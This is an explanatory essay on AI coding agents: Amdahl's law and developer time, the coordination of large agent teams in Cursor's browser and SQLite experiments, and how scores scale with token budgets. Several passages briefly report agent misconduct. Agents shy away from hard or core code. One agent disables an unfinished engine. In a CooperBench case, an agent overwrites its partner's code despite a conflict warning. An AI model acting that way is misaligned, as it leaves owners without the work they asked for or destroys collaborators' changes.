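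The strict argument is too strong because many decisions have a conventional answer or do not matter. The shop's owner does not care what the agent calls a variable, and any competent programmer knows that a payment form should reject a card number with letters in it. The specification needs to cover only the choices that matter to the owner and have no conventional answer. Those may fit on a page for a payment button, but for returned furniture they include a rule that nobody at the shop has made yet.

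O'Reilly's *the right amount of spec for agentic development* reaches a similar view by considering cost, and argues that most work is cheapest with a moderate amount of specification. It observes that teams used to discover missing requirements when a reviewer spotted an odd case or a tester tried something nobody had described. An agent that fills the gap with a plausible guess removes these chances to notice it. The guess may well be right, but the owner might never learn that there was a choice.

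### Amdahl's law and the working week

How much the rest of the job matters depends on how large it is. Gene Amdahl, a computer engineer, gave the usual formula in 1967 for computers in which only part of the work can go faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on the improved part, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is the overall speedup. *Amdahl’s law and agentic coding* gives the example of a meal that takes 15 minutes of chopping and 45 of roasting. Buying chopped vegetables cuts the preparation to one minute, but dinner still takes 46 minutes, down from 60.

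If coding takes 40% of a developer's time and becomes 100 times faster, then S = 1 / (0.6 + 0.004), or about 1.66. Most of that gain comes from the first tenfold increase in coding speed, which brings S to about 1.56. Even instant coding would raise it only to about 1.67. Brooks's nine-tenths rule follows from the same arithmetic, since a tenfold overall gain requires f to be at least 0.9 even if the improved part takes no time.

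Surveys usually put the share of developers' time spent coding well below 40%. For *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 how they had spent their last five working days. Writing new features took about 11% of their time, meetings and other communication 12%, debugging 9%, designing systems 6% and reviewing code 5%. Only 8% of the developers they invited answered, and Microsoft was in the middle of a security drive, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But Atlassian's *AI adoption is rising, but friction persists* reports a similar 16% for coding. The *Global Code Time Report*, which used recorded activity, found medians of 46 to 55 minutes of active coding a day, or about a tenth of an eight-hour day.

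The share of working time spent coding depends heavily on how coding is defined. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) collects several of these studies and cites another in which coding takes up more than 60% of working time when it includes related tasks such as debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Agents also debug and refactor, so the figures based on narrower definitions understate how much work agents can speed up.

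| What counts as coding | f | Speedup if coding is 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New features at Microsoft (Kumar and colleagues) | 0.11 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Coding in Atlassian's survey | 0.16 | 1.17 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| The furniture shop's 12 hours in 40 | 0.30 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| Coding with debugging and refactoring (*Knowledge Activation*) | 0.60 | 2.17 | 2.46 | 2.50 |

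Even in the bottom row, going from 10 times faster to 100 times faster adds little. A company that has already sped up its coding would gain very little from paying for ten times as many agents.

The law can overstate the speedup from agents, because it assumes that the rest of the work stays the same. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), 16 of 20 practitioners said that agents had made implementation faster. One of them said, "Writing code isn't the slow bit, it never was." The study distinguishes existing bottlenecks that faster coding exposed from new work that the agents' code created. If checking agents' output adds time equal to 10% of the original job, the speedup in the 40% example falls from 1.7 to 1.4.

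Amdahl's formula can also make agents look worse than they are, because it compares the time for a fixed job, and people change what they build when building gets cheaper. Lattner expects more software, including tools that nobody had thought worth the cost, and he is especially confident about rewrites and moves between systems. The developer who needed a week for instalments might add a stock forecast in the same week, and the formula would not count the forecast's value.

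Lattner nevertheless argues, as Brooks would have, that "design and stewardship become more important" as agents take over implementation, because someone has to choose what should exist and keep it understandable for years. He also doubts that anyone has worked out who will maintain all the new code. At Modular, his company, engineers remain responsible for the correctness of code that AI writes, and he asks them to put more effort into documentation and clear design. In his view, agents can easily extend a well-organised system, but they add to the confusion in a badly organised one.

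### Giving agents the rest of the job

People who expect scaling to be enough can accept Amdahl's law and dispute the value of f. Agents can also write specifications, review changes and run the finished software, which moves time from the fixed part of the formula to the part that speeds up. An agent that did 80% of a job 10 times faster would speed up the whole job about 3.6 times. That is more than twice the speedup from making coding instant if coding is 40% of the job.

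This has started to happen. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) used a model to classify about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent on operating software, such as deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%. The share spent on writing documents and analysing data rose from about 10% to 20%, while the share spent on fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. These are shares of sessions with one company's product, not of people's working time, but the direction supports the reply.

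In the same data, people still made about 70% of the planning decisions in a session on average, such as what to do and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Sessions ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time when the user seemed a novice at the task, and 28% to 33% of the time when the user seemed to have at least a moderate grasp of it. Whether the user was a professional programmer mattered much less. This fits the view that the scarce skill is understanding the problem, although an agent that understood it better might need less from the user. The study leaves out unattended runs, where people presumably decide less.

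Developers are cautious about using agents on software that other people depend on. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) used agents to draft requirements and analyse logs as well as to code. But on large companies' live products, they usually gave agents only small tasks, which one participant said took an agent between a few dozen seconds and a minute. They let agents run longer on prototypes.

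Code review is proving slow to automate. The engineer who writes the blog *Software Engineering* reported in September 2026 that a bot was approving and merging 15% of his team's proposed changes with no human involved. By November the share was about 16%, well short of his 60% target, and he was still "drowning in code review". By contrast, about 80% of engineers in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) said they spent less time writing code, and more reported spending less time on testing than reported spending more. The researchers had expected the opposite result for testing, and suspect that people may not count checking an agent's output as testing.

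Some of the remaining work needs a person's authority more than skill. An agent could ask the shop's warehouse about partial returns, compare the possible rules and recommend one, but the owner would still have to accept the rule and would bear the loss if it was a bad one. How much time this takes depends on how much the owner is willing to delegate, which a larger token budget does not determine. Even Erdil and colleagues, who expect machines to do the whole job eventually, think that although AI will soon write most of the code, software engineering may be among the last white-collar jobs to disappear completely.

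### Where the three views part

People who trust scale, people who blame the models and people who look outside the code expect different answers to these questions:

- Can hundreds of agents extend one codebase without wrecking its design, or does the work of keeping them consistent eat up the gain?
- Does ten times the token budget still buy much after the first few attempts, and would the same money do more if it went to a better model?
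- When one instance makes a mistake, how often does another instance of the same model catch it?
- How far does agents' performance fall when nobody has supplied good tests, and can they write the missing tests themselves?
- In companies where agents write most of the code, do customers get better software sooner, or do the saved hours go into review, meetings and waiting for decisions?

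## Whether many agents can work on one codebase

Agents working on the same codebase can overwrite each other's changes, write the same component twice, or write parts that do not work together. Human teams have the same problems and limit them with meetings, code review and rules about who owns which files, but hundreds of agents change code too quickly for these methods to work.

Even if agents never interfere with each other's work, Amdahl's law limits how much faster a team can finish than a single agent. If agents can do 90% of a job in parallel and must do the rest in sequence, 20 agents finish about 7 times faster than one, and 2,000 agents only about 10 times faster. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that the law sets an upper bound for teams of models. Teams gained most on coding tasks with independent parts and almost nothing on tasks in which each step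 depended on the previous one. The researchers assigned the parts in advance, so the agents avoided much of the difficulty of a real project.

### Cursor's web browser

Cursor makes a programming tool built around AI agents. In November 2025 Wilson Lin, an engineer there, began using agents to write a web browser as a personal project, according to *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026). A browser is very complex, but public standards describe in detail what it should do, and anyone can see whether a page looks right. Single agents made good progress, so Cursor took over the project to find out what a team of agents could do.

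Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes early designs that failed. At the start, all agents had equal status. Each read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and recorded its progress there. A lock let only one agent at a time change the file, so that two agents could not claim the same task. But agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and some changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

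Lin's team then removed the locks. Any agent could read the file, and a write failed if the file had changed since the agent read it. This was more robust, but with nobody in charge, the agents made small, safe changes and avoided the hard parts. Work continued for long periods without progress.

Splitting the agents into planners and workers solved most of this. Planners explored the code, created tasks and could start more planners for particular areas. A worker took one task, finished it and added its change to the shared code without consulting other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. The team also tried an integrator, an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts, but dropped it because it held up more work than it saved.

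At the peak, about 2,000 agents were running at once, about 300 per machine. In nearly a week, the agents wrote more than a million lines of code. Lin could stop a run but not steer it. Lin showed Willison one machine where 9 planners and 111 active workers were working on page styling. After 46 hours, its counters showed 12.9 billion tokens in one direction and 514 million in the other.

The browser displayed GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN slowly but usably. It could not run JavaScript, the language behind most interactive pages, because an agent had switched off the unfinished JavaScript engine. Lin never meant the browser for everyday use. The agents used existing libraries for some parts, including a page-layout library that Lin thought they should perhaps have written themselves, though he had never told them which parts to write. One agent added a ready-made JavaScript engine because it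 needed one before the agents writing the browser's own had finished.

Most changes merged without a conflict, which occurs when two agents have altered the same lines and the merging software cannot tell which version to keep. Lin credited the planners with dividing the work into areas that rarely overlapped. The harness let agents commit code that briefly broke the program, because requiring error-free commits would have made them wait for each other. Other agents usually fixed the errors within a few commits, and the error rate stayed stable.

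So hundreds of agents can keep working on one codebase without bringing each other to a halt. We don't know whether 2,000 agents achieved more than 200 would have, because Lin gave neither a test score nor a comparison with a smaller team.

### SQLite from its manual

In July 2026, Cursor tested its old harness and a rebuilt one on a task it could score. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the agents had to rebuild the database engine SQLite in the programming language Rust, working from SQLite's 835-page manual. They had no access to the source code, the original program, its tests or the internet. Cursor then graded their database on a held-out suite of millions of queries with known answers. The agents did not know the suite existed, and Lin's team read the code afterwards to check for shortcuts.

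The new harness kept planners and workers but changed almost everything about how they coordinated. Cursor replaced Git, the standard software for tracking changes to code, with its own system. The new system peaks at about 1,000 commits a second, compared with about 1,000 an hour in the browser project. Every change passes through this system, so the harness also first detects collisions there.

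Two planners with no information about each other sometimes designed the same thing in different parts of the code. One run of the old harness ended up with three separate SQL packages. Lin's team fixed this by instructing each planner to make design decisions itself instead of passing them down, and to divide the work so that no two areas it hands out require the same decision.

Planners that did have information about each other could repeatedly undo each other's changes to the same files. Merge software can't resolve this conflict, because the planners have incompatible designs for the code. Planners now record decisions in shared design documents. Code that depends on a decision includes a reference to its document, and the compiler checks that reference. When two planners' decisions conflict, a reconciler merges the documents, and the result reaches the dependent code through the references.

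Workers also ran into merge conflicts. To resolve one properly, a worker has to stop and understand what the other agent was trying to do, but workers instead overwrote the other change or abandoned their own. A neutral agent now resolves these conflicts. This restores part of the integrator's job, which Cursor had eliminated in January because Lin thought workers could handle conflicts themselves. The parts of a browser may be easier to keep separate than those of a database.

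Nearly all the agents edited certain files. Each agent added a little code, but none was responsible for a file's length, so these files grew and became slow to compare and merge. Workers can now flag such a file, and the harness then blocks new commits to it while another agent splits it into smaller files.

Agents were also too cautious. They had learned from working on people's projects to leave core code alone, even when it needed to change. The new harness lets an agent make a small change to the core that deliberately breaks other code, and leave a comment explaining why. Everything that relied on the old design then fails to compile, and each agent that hits one of these errors finds the comment and updates its own part.

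The harness also stacks several kinds of review, and it gives each new agent a short guide that earlier agents wrote for their successors. Lin compares the two harnesses with the same models and time limit:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests passed after four hours, four model mixes | 11% to 77% | 73% to 85% |
| Merge conflicts with Grok 4.5 | over 70,000 in under two hours | under 1,000 in four hours |
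| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages with Grok 4.5 | 54 | 9 |
| Lines of engine code, Fable 5 planning for Composer 2.5 | 64,305 | 9,908 |
| Lines of engine code, Opus 4.8 planning for Composer 2.5 | 19,013 | 4,645 |

With Grok 4.5, the old harness made about 68,000 commits in its first two hours, roughly 70 times the new harness's pace. But it had even more conflicts than commits, and the conflict rate was still rising when Lin's team paused the run. Given more time, all four runs of the new harness passed the whole test suite. The old harness also passed it with Fable 5, but needed more than six times as much code, which somebody would have to maintain.

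The gap in conflicts is so wide that chance is an unlikely explanation. It is harder to say which remedy mattered, because Cursor introduced them together and Lin reports one run of each harness per model mix. The test suite checks whether the database returns the right answers, but a database also has to be fast and survive a power cut. Most importantly, Lin compares one team of agents with another and gives no score for a single agent on the same task, so the experiment does not show that the task needed a team.

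### Who should plan and who should write

The cost of a run depended heavily on which models planned and which wrote the code. A run cost $10,565 when GPT-5.5 did both, and $1,339 when Opus 4.8 planned and Composer 2.5, a fast and cheap model, wrote the code. The coding workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run and usually over 90%, so their token price mattered most. The GPT-5.5 workers cost $9,373 and the Composer workers $411. Planning costs differed much less, at roughly $1,200 and $930.

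The run cost substantially more with Fable 5, the better planner, than with Opus 4.8. Fable 5 cost about twice as much per token but planned so briefly that planning cost slightly less. The workers following its plans, however, used several times as many tokens. Lin does not explain why, but shorter plans may have left more for the workers to figure out.

These results support the reply that only a small part of the work needs good judgement. But *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the reverse. It used ProgramBench, a benchmark that gives agents a finished program and its documentation, but not its code, and asks them to write a program that behaves the same way. When a strong model led the team and cheap models wrote the code, the team did worse than the strong model alone and cost more. When the cheap models only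 explored the program and planned, and the strong model wrote the code, the team got 47.5% of the gain of an all-strong team for 13.9% of its extra cost.

The tasks may explain the difference. In ProgramBench, much of the work is finding out what the original program does, and cheap agents can try out its commands in parallel and report back. Cursor's planners had a long manual that already described the behaviour, so they could write detailed instructions for workers. Samway and colleagues ran a smaller test on Commit0, in which agents fill in Python libraries whose files and empty functions already exist. These supplied most of the plan, and extra workers helped most when they wrote code.

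### Small contexts or many hands

Lin suspects that Cursor's gains come more from keeping each agent's context small than from working in parallel. A single agent has to keep the overall goal, its current position and the details of the code in one context window for the whole job, and it tends either to lose track of the goal or to do the details badly. In Cursor's teams, planners never write code, so the details don't displace the plan in their context, and workers can use their whole context for one narrow task.

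If that is right, one agent that occasionally starts afresh should get some of the benefit of a team without the cost. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, tested this with OpenAI's Codex. They first let each agent stop when it judged its task complete. On randomly drawn tasks, a main agent that could start up to 20 subagents passed about 1 to 5 percentage points more of the held-out tests than a single agent, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better.

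The gain was larger on hard tasks, and much of it came from checking. On one such task, rebuilding a tool for managing database structures, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped after passing 47% of the tests, while a team passed 77%. A single agent passed 75% when Lyu and colleagues told it to try out the original program's whole interface before writing anything. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, a single agent passed 88% without that instruction, and a team added only two percentage points.

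Then they had agents keep working on three hard tasks until they used up a budget of up to 20 hours of agent time. A single agent that kept resuming the same conversation ended up making small edits to the same code. A chain of fresh sessions, each starting from the code the last one left, made faster early progress on all three tasks. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the chain also finished clearly higher on one of them. This supports Lin's suspicion fairly directly.

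Small contexts did not fully explain the teams' lead. At equal cost, teams still overtook single agents late in these long runs, unless the team's code broke. Teams wrote more files and shorter functions, and their remaining lead was large on a task where the single agent had put nearly all its code in one file. Where the single agent had divided its code into modules, the team's lead was small or the single agent was ahead. Three tasks are too few to settle how much each factor contributes, and nobody has run the same comparison with hundreds of agents.

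### How split work fails to fit

The most careful study of collisions, *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), uses only two agents and gives each a separate request in the same project. For example, one agent might be asked to make sorting ignore capitalization, and the other to allow sorting in descending order. Each change is simple alone, but both agents rewrite the same line.

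A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests satisfied them together in 62% of such conflicting cases. Two agents working at the same time, unaware of each other, did so in 16%. When the requests did not conflict but had to share an interface, the single agent succeeded in 86% of cases and the two agents in 57%.

Letting the agents talk to each other hardly helped. A shared message file brought success on the conflicting requests to 20% or 22%. The best messaging arrangement, which gave agents inboxes and required them to announce each intended change, reached 32% but cost more than twice as much as the single agent. Agents mostly discussed the right things but read messages too late, or agreed on a design and then failed to carry it out. Taking turns worked far better. When one agent finished before the other started, they succeeded 54% of the time, at about the same cost as working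 simultaneously.

When parallel agents failed on conflicting requests, each agent's change usually passed its own tests, but no way of combining the changes passed the joint tests. Nearly all of these cases produced a merge conflict, so the harness would at least detect them. Failures on requests that shared an interface were harder to detect. In just over half of them, the changes merged cleanly, and the program broke because the agents had chosen different names or data formats.

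Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports similar results from CooperBench, a set of more than 650 tasks for pairs of agents. Pairs lost nearly half of a single agent's ability, and messages made almost no difference. In one exchange, an agent warned that a planned edit would cause a merge conflict. Its partner replied that it would add the complete section anyway, and overwrote the first agent's code.

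Ordinary tests can miss this kind of failure. In *AsynCodeBench*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) identified 52 places in 19 real tasks where one agent's code depended on another's, and wrote a check for each. Of the ten openly available models they tested, six did better in their best team arrangement than alone, and four did worse. In 190 runs with a manager that could advise but not edit code, teams passed 48% of the ordinary tests on average but satisfied only 19% of the dependencies. In 26 of those runs, the team passed at least 80% of the ordinary tests without satisfying any dependencies.

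These studies can be reconciled with Cursor's experience. When Mediratta and colleagues gave both conflicting requests to one coordinating agent, which then delegated each to a subagent, the success rate was 58%, close to the single agent's 62%. In the independent pairs, neither agent had seen both requests. A planner that has to settle shared decisions before delegating fills that gap. This works for Cursor because the whole team has one goal. In a large company, the requests come from hundreds of people who may not know of each other, and Mediratta and colleagues doubt that one coordinator could collect them all.

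### Where extra agents stop helping

Some studies put the useful size of a team far below Cursor's. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team design. They compared a single agent with independent agents, agents under a coordinator, agents that debated as equals, and a mixture of coordination and debate. Each design had the same total number of reasoning tokens to spend. The number of turns, meaning exchanges in which a model reasons and responds, rose faster than the number of agents:

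T = 2.72 · (n + 0.5)^1.724

Here n is the number of agents and T is the team's total number of turns. The formula gives about 24 turns for three agents and about 157 for ten.

The budget averaged 4,800 tokens per trial. A single agent took about 7 turns, or nearly 700 tokens per turn. Three agents have about 200 tokens per turn, and ten would have about 30, barely enough for two sentences. Kim and colleagues therefore conclude that with a fixed budget, each agent's reasoning becomes too limited beyond three or four agents. The exponent describes averages across designs that behaved quite differently. In teams of three, independent agents took about 11 turns and debating agents took 26.

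On the software issues in SWE-bench Verified, every team design did slightly worse than a single agent, but each combination was tested on only 20 issues, so the individual differences are unreliable. Across the benchmarks, teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. Kim and colleagues call this threshold a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal principle, in the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026).

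The ceiling of three or four agents is weak evidence about Cursor's teams. A single machine in the browser project processed more than two million times as many tokens as one of these trials. An agent with 30 tokens per turn can't read a file, let alone plan a component. Issue fixing also leaves little work to divide among agents, since most fixes change a few lines in one place.

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) describes a team in which a manager agent worked out which files depended on which and gave each part of the work to an engineer agent with its own copy of the code. Each engineer had to test its changes before the manager merged them, and resolve any conflicts itself. On a small version of Commit0, a team of four engineers running Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 59.1%, against 53.1% for a single agent. The team cost about four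 times as much and took more than twice as long, partly because the manager still merged changes one at a time.

Four engineer agents did better than two, but eight did worse than four. Each engineer had its own allowance of steps, so a shared budget can't explain the decline. Geng and Neubig blame finer division of the work, which made agents edit closely related files, and a manager that struggled to keep track of everyone. Results also depended heavily on which files the manager assigned. In one project, a run passed 34.3% of the tests when the manager assigned an engineer to a file that most other files relied on. Another run, in which the manager never assigned that file, passed 8.7%, half the single-agent score.

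But the decline at eight engineers came largely from the harness rather than the task. On the same set of projects, *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) reports that scores rose steadily as the maximum number of engineers went from two to eight. The number of projects with at least 99% of tests passing rose from 7 to 10 out of 16. The paper's harness, STORM, has agents resolve each conflict while they still have the relevant reasoning in context, instead of leaving it for the final merge. The manager also used only as many engineers as it needed and never assigned more than two to the simplest projects. STORM ran on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may account for some of the improvement.

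### Brooks's law for agents

In his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks gave the rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The newcomers take time to learn the project, and the people already on it have to stop and teach them. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) connects the rule to communication, which can grow with the square of the team's size. Among n people there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a team of 8 has 28 pairs and a team of 32 has 496.

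Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for this effect by having between 1 and 32 agents build eight web applications, such as a shop and a library system. The tokens used per agent fell as the number of agents increased to about eight, then rose. Wu and colleagues call eight the efficient size.

The average per agent is a misleading measure of efficiency, because an idle agent would lower it. A company pays for the total, which rose with every increase in team size. The experiment also did not measure whether larger teams finished sooner or built better applications, so it can't show whether Brooks's law holds for agents.

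In a separate comparison in the same paper, Wu and colleagues tested a team of agents, made up of a coordinator and specialists, against Claude Code on five small web applications. The team completed 85.7% of the required functions and Claude Code completed 82.0%, using nearly the same number of tokens. But the team took an average of 215 seconds, compared with 160 for Claude Code, so adding agents delayed these small projects.

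### Fixed and growing budgets

Much of the disagreement about team size arises because experiments hold different things constant. Suppose, with invented figures, that each agent must read 50,000 tokens of code and notes before it can do anything useful. If the team shares a budget of 1 million tokens, a single agent has 950,000 left for work. Ten agents have 500,000 left between them, and twenty have none.

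If each agent has its own budget of one million tokens, twenty agents have 19 million tokens left for work, twenty times as many as one agent. The agents cooperate no better than before, but the larger total budget covers the extra reading.

Increasing the token budget with each new agent doesn't remove the limit if every agent has to talk to every other. If each agent adds 950,000 tokens and each pair uses 1,000 on messages, the amount left for work stops rising at about 950 agents, when nearly half of all tokens go to messages. At 1,900 agents, almost nothing is left. But if each agent talks only to its planner and uses 10,000 tokens on messages, every new agent adds 940,000 tokens of work, however large the team. Cursor's tree of planners and workers aims for this, but it succeeds only while the planners can find tasks whose workers don't need to talk to each other.

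For most coding tasks so far, a team of agents has not been a better use of a fixed budget than a single agent, but teams do better when the budget can grow. Samway and colleagues found that teams made up entirely of strong agents beat single agents on ProgramBench but cost three to seven times as much. The benefit of adding agents also depended on their role. Adding planners kept raising the score, but adding coders stopped helping beyond four, because the extra coders split the program into more files for the lead agent to fit together.

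The size of the job also matters. *The Novelty Bottleneck* contrasts Amdahl's law, which assumes a fixed job, with Gustafson's law, in which people use extra capacity to take on a larger job in the same time. A browser has so many features that planners can keep finding separate work for a thousand agents. The furniture shop's instalment option would split into only three or four separate tasks. A team of sixteen agents working on Anthropic's C compiler also ran out of separate work, but because every agent got stuck on the same bug.

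### Trammell's model

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) builds a limit of this kind into a model of research. Phil Trammell is head of economics at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Standard economic models allow for diminishing returns to research, but they assume that enough researchers could make technology advance arbitrarily fast. Trammell thinks this is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

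In Trammell's model, the research effort that actually counts is

effective research = min(R, P)

where R stands for the available research inputs, such as researchers and computing power, and P for how much of them the current "parallelization technology" can put to use at once. That technology includes anything that helps people or machines divide work, do it at the same time and put the results together. Trammell's example is Anthropic's development of agent teams. If P is smaller than R, hiring more researchers or running more agents does nothing until someone raises P.

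This matters most if AI takes over AI research. Better AI would then supply more research effort, which would produce better AI, and progress might keep accelerating. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs grow, it never holds progress back, and the standard prediction stands.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs grow, but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without end, only more slowly.
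- If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but progress does not keep accelerating.

Trammell expects agents to be easier to coordinate than people in some respects. New instances can start with the same knowledge and share code and records without years of training, which removes one of the causes of Brooks's law. This might allow a large one-time increase in the size of a useful team. But some experiments have steps that must be done in order, and a larger team still needs enough separate tasks to occupy all its agents.

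Nobody knows which case is closest to the truth. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, such as making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient. Researchers could then see how large a group can get before extra agents start to duplicate work or get in each other's way, and how much that limit rises with better harnesses. Cursor's SQLite experiment changed the harness while keeping the models and the time limit the same, and scores rose with every mix of models. But it did not vary the number of agents, so it can't show how many more agents could work usefully with the new harness.

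## How much larger token budgets buy

A team of agents usually uses more tokens than a single agent, so a team may succeed because of the extra tokens rather than the teamwork. Tests that give one agent a very large token budget show the effect of the tokens alone. MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, has one of the largest budgets among these tests.

### Rebuilding a program without its code

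Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes 25 programs that agents have to rebuild without seeing the source code, including Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for bioinformatics and cryptography. The agent gets the documentation, some example tests, and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It has no internet access, but it can run its own code against the visible tests any number of times.

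The new program must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test. On average, 34% of the tests are held out. Epoch AI grades the agent's code in a separate environment that does not contain the original program, so the code can't pass by calling it. The simple harness runs one agent with a command line, a file editor and compaction. MirrorCode therefore tests the effect of a large token budget but doesn't test teams of agents.

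Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, though it did not time one doing the work. At an assumed $100 an hour and 40 hours a week, the engineer would cost $8,000 to $68,000, or roughly 30 to 270 times as much. Strictly speaking, the agent failed the task, because its best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and got one rare case wrong in a command for editing dates.

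Another run, on one of the largest programs, lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, which would pay for 26 hours of the engineer's time. No model had solved any of the large programs when the benchmark came out in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, so this run presumably failed too. Epoch AI thinks the most complex programs would take a person months. Ten such runs would have cost about half as much as three months of the engineer's work, so price was not the obstacle.

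Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks at release, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 32%. Every model reliably rebuilt the small programs. According to The Decoder, failed attempts typically still passed at least 90% of the tests, and the best models of a year earlier would have scored only about 30%.

These programs are open source, so the models may have seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation. Models rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some that they apparently had. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results, though it may have helped.

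Epoch AI has since made the benchmark harder by dropping the small programs. Its leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, while most tasks had a limit of 1 billion tokens at release. At Fable 5.2's late-2026 prices, 10 billion input tokens would cost $2,000 if the provider had cached all of them and $80,000 if it had cached none. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, so they don't show how much the same model gains from ten times the token budget.

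### Why each gain costs more than the last

A benchmark contains easy and hard tasks. The first tokens solve the easy ones, and those that remain need longer runs or many more attempts. Over a limited range, the success rate therefore often follows a curve like this:

s = a + b · log₁₀ T

Here s is the share of tasks solved, T is the spending per task, a is a constant, and b is the gain from each tenfold increase in spending. If b is 10 percentage points and an agent solves half its tasks at $10 each, it will solve 60% at $100 and 70% at $1,000. The first 10-point gain costs an extra $90 per task, and the second costs an extra $900. The curve must eventually flatten, since no agent can solve more than 100% of its tasks.

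*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* found that performance in competitive programming rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens. But it compared successive versions of a model during reinforcement learning, so the later versions had both more training and longer reasoning. Giving a finished model a larger token budget might improve performance less.

*FC-SWE* (2026) reports token use for repeated attempts at 500 software tasks. The starting model needed about 8.2 million tokens per task to solve half of them and 13.6 million to solve 60%, so the extra ten percentage points took about 65% more tokens. After reinforcement learning with the paper's method, the model reached 60% with 5.1 million, less than the starting model had needed for 50%. These counts are approximate and assume that someone can recognise a correct solution and stop further attempts.

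Diminishing returns do not make a large budget a bad purchase if the work is valuable enough. On the curve above, a user who values a solved task at V dollars should keep spending until

T = b · V / ln 10

because beyond that point another dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of expected success. With b at 10 points, a task worth $8,000 (the low estimate for gotree) justifies spending about $350, and one worth $68,000 justifies about $3,000. If b is only 1 point, the same tasks justify about $35 and $300. A company deciding on a token budget therefore needs to know the slope for its own kind of work, and published measurements of that slope differ widely.

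### Raising the budget on the same tasks

The most systematic measurements come from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute. They used seven benchmarks, two of them for software. SWE-Bench Pro consists of problems from real software projects, and TerminalBench consists of command-line tasks for an agent. On these, they tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

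Each agent had a budget of up to 30 million tokens per run on SWE-Bench Pro and 10 million on TerminalBench. The harness compacted the context whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. An agent could submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs, the harness reported whether each answer was right, and in the other half it only confirmed that the answer was saved. A separate model ended a run once the agent had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row.

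The table compares the largest budget that evaluators normally use with the study's larger budget. FrontierMath has advanced mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam has expert questions from many fields. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, assuming scores follow the logarithmic curve.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
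|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that budgets beyond the usual ones would add little to scores on the two software benchmarks. This looks right for SWE-Bench Pro, but the gain on TerminalBench was fairly large for a budget increase of only 37%. If the slope held, ten times the tokens would add about as much there as in mathematics. This estimate is rough because the gain differed a lot from model to model.

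Their own test for a plateau supports the same conclusion. They treat a curve as nearly flat if the last doubling of the budget adds less than about 0.3 percentage points, or 1 point per tenfold increase. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving faster than that at 10 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, some but not all of the curves had flattened.

A plateau can have different causes. On another benchmark, a simulated cyberattack in 32 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving because the later steps seemed to be beyond it, and the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview did so because it had already completed most of them.

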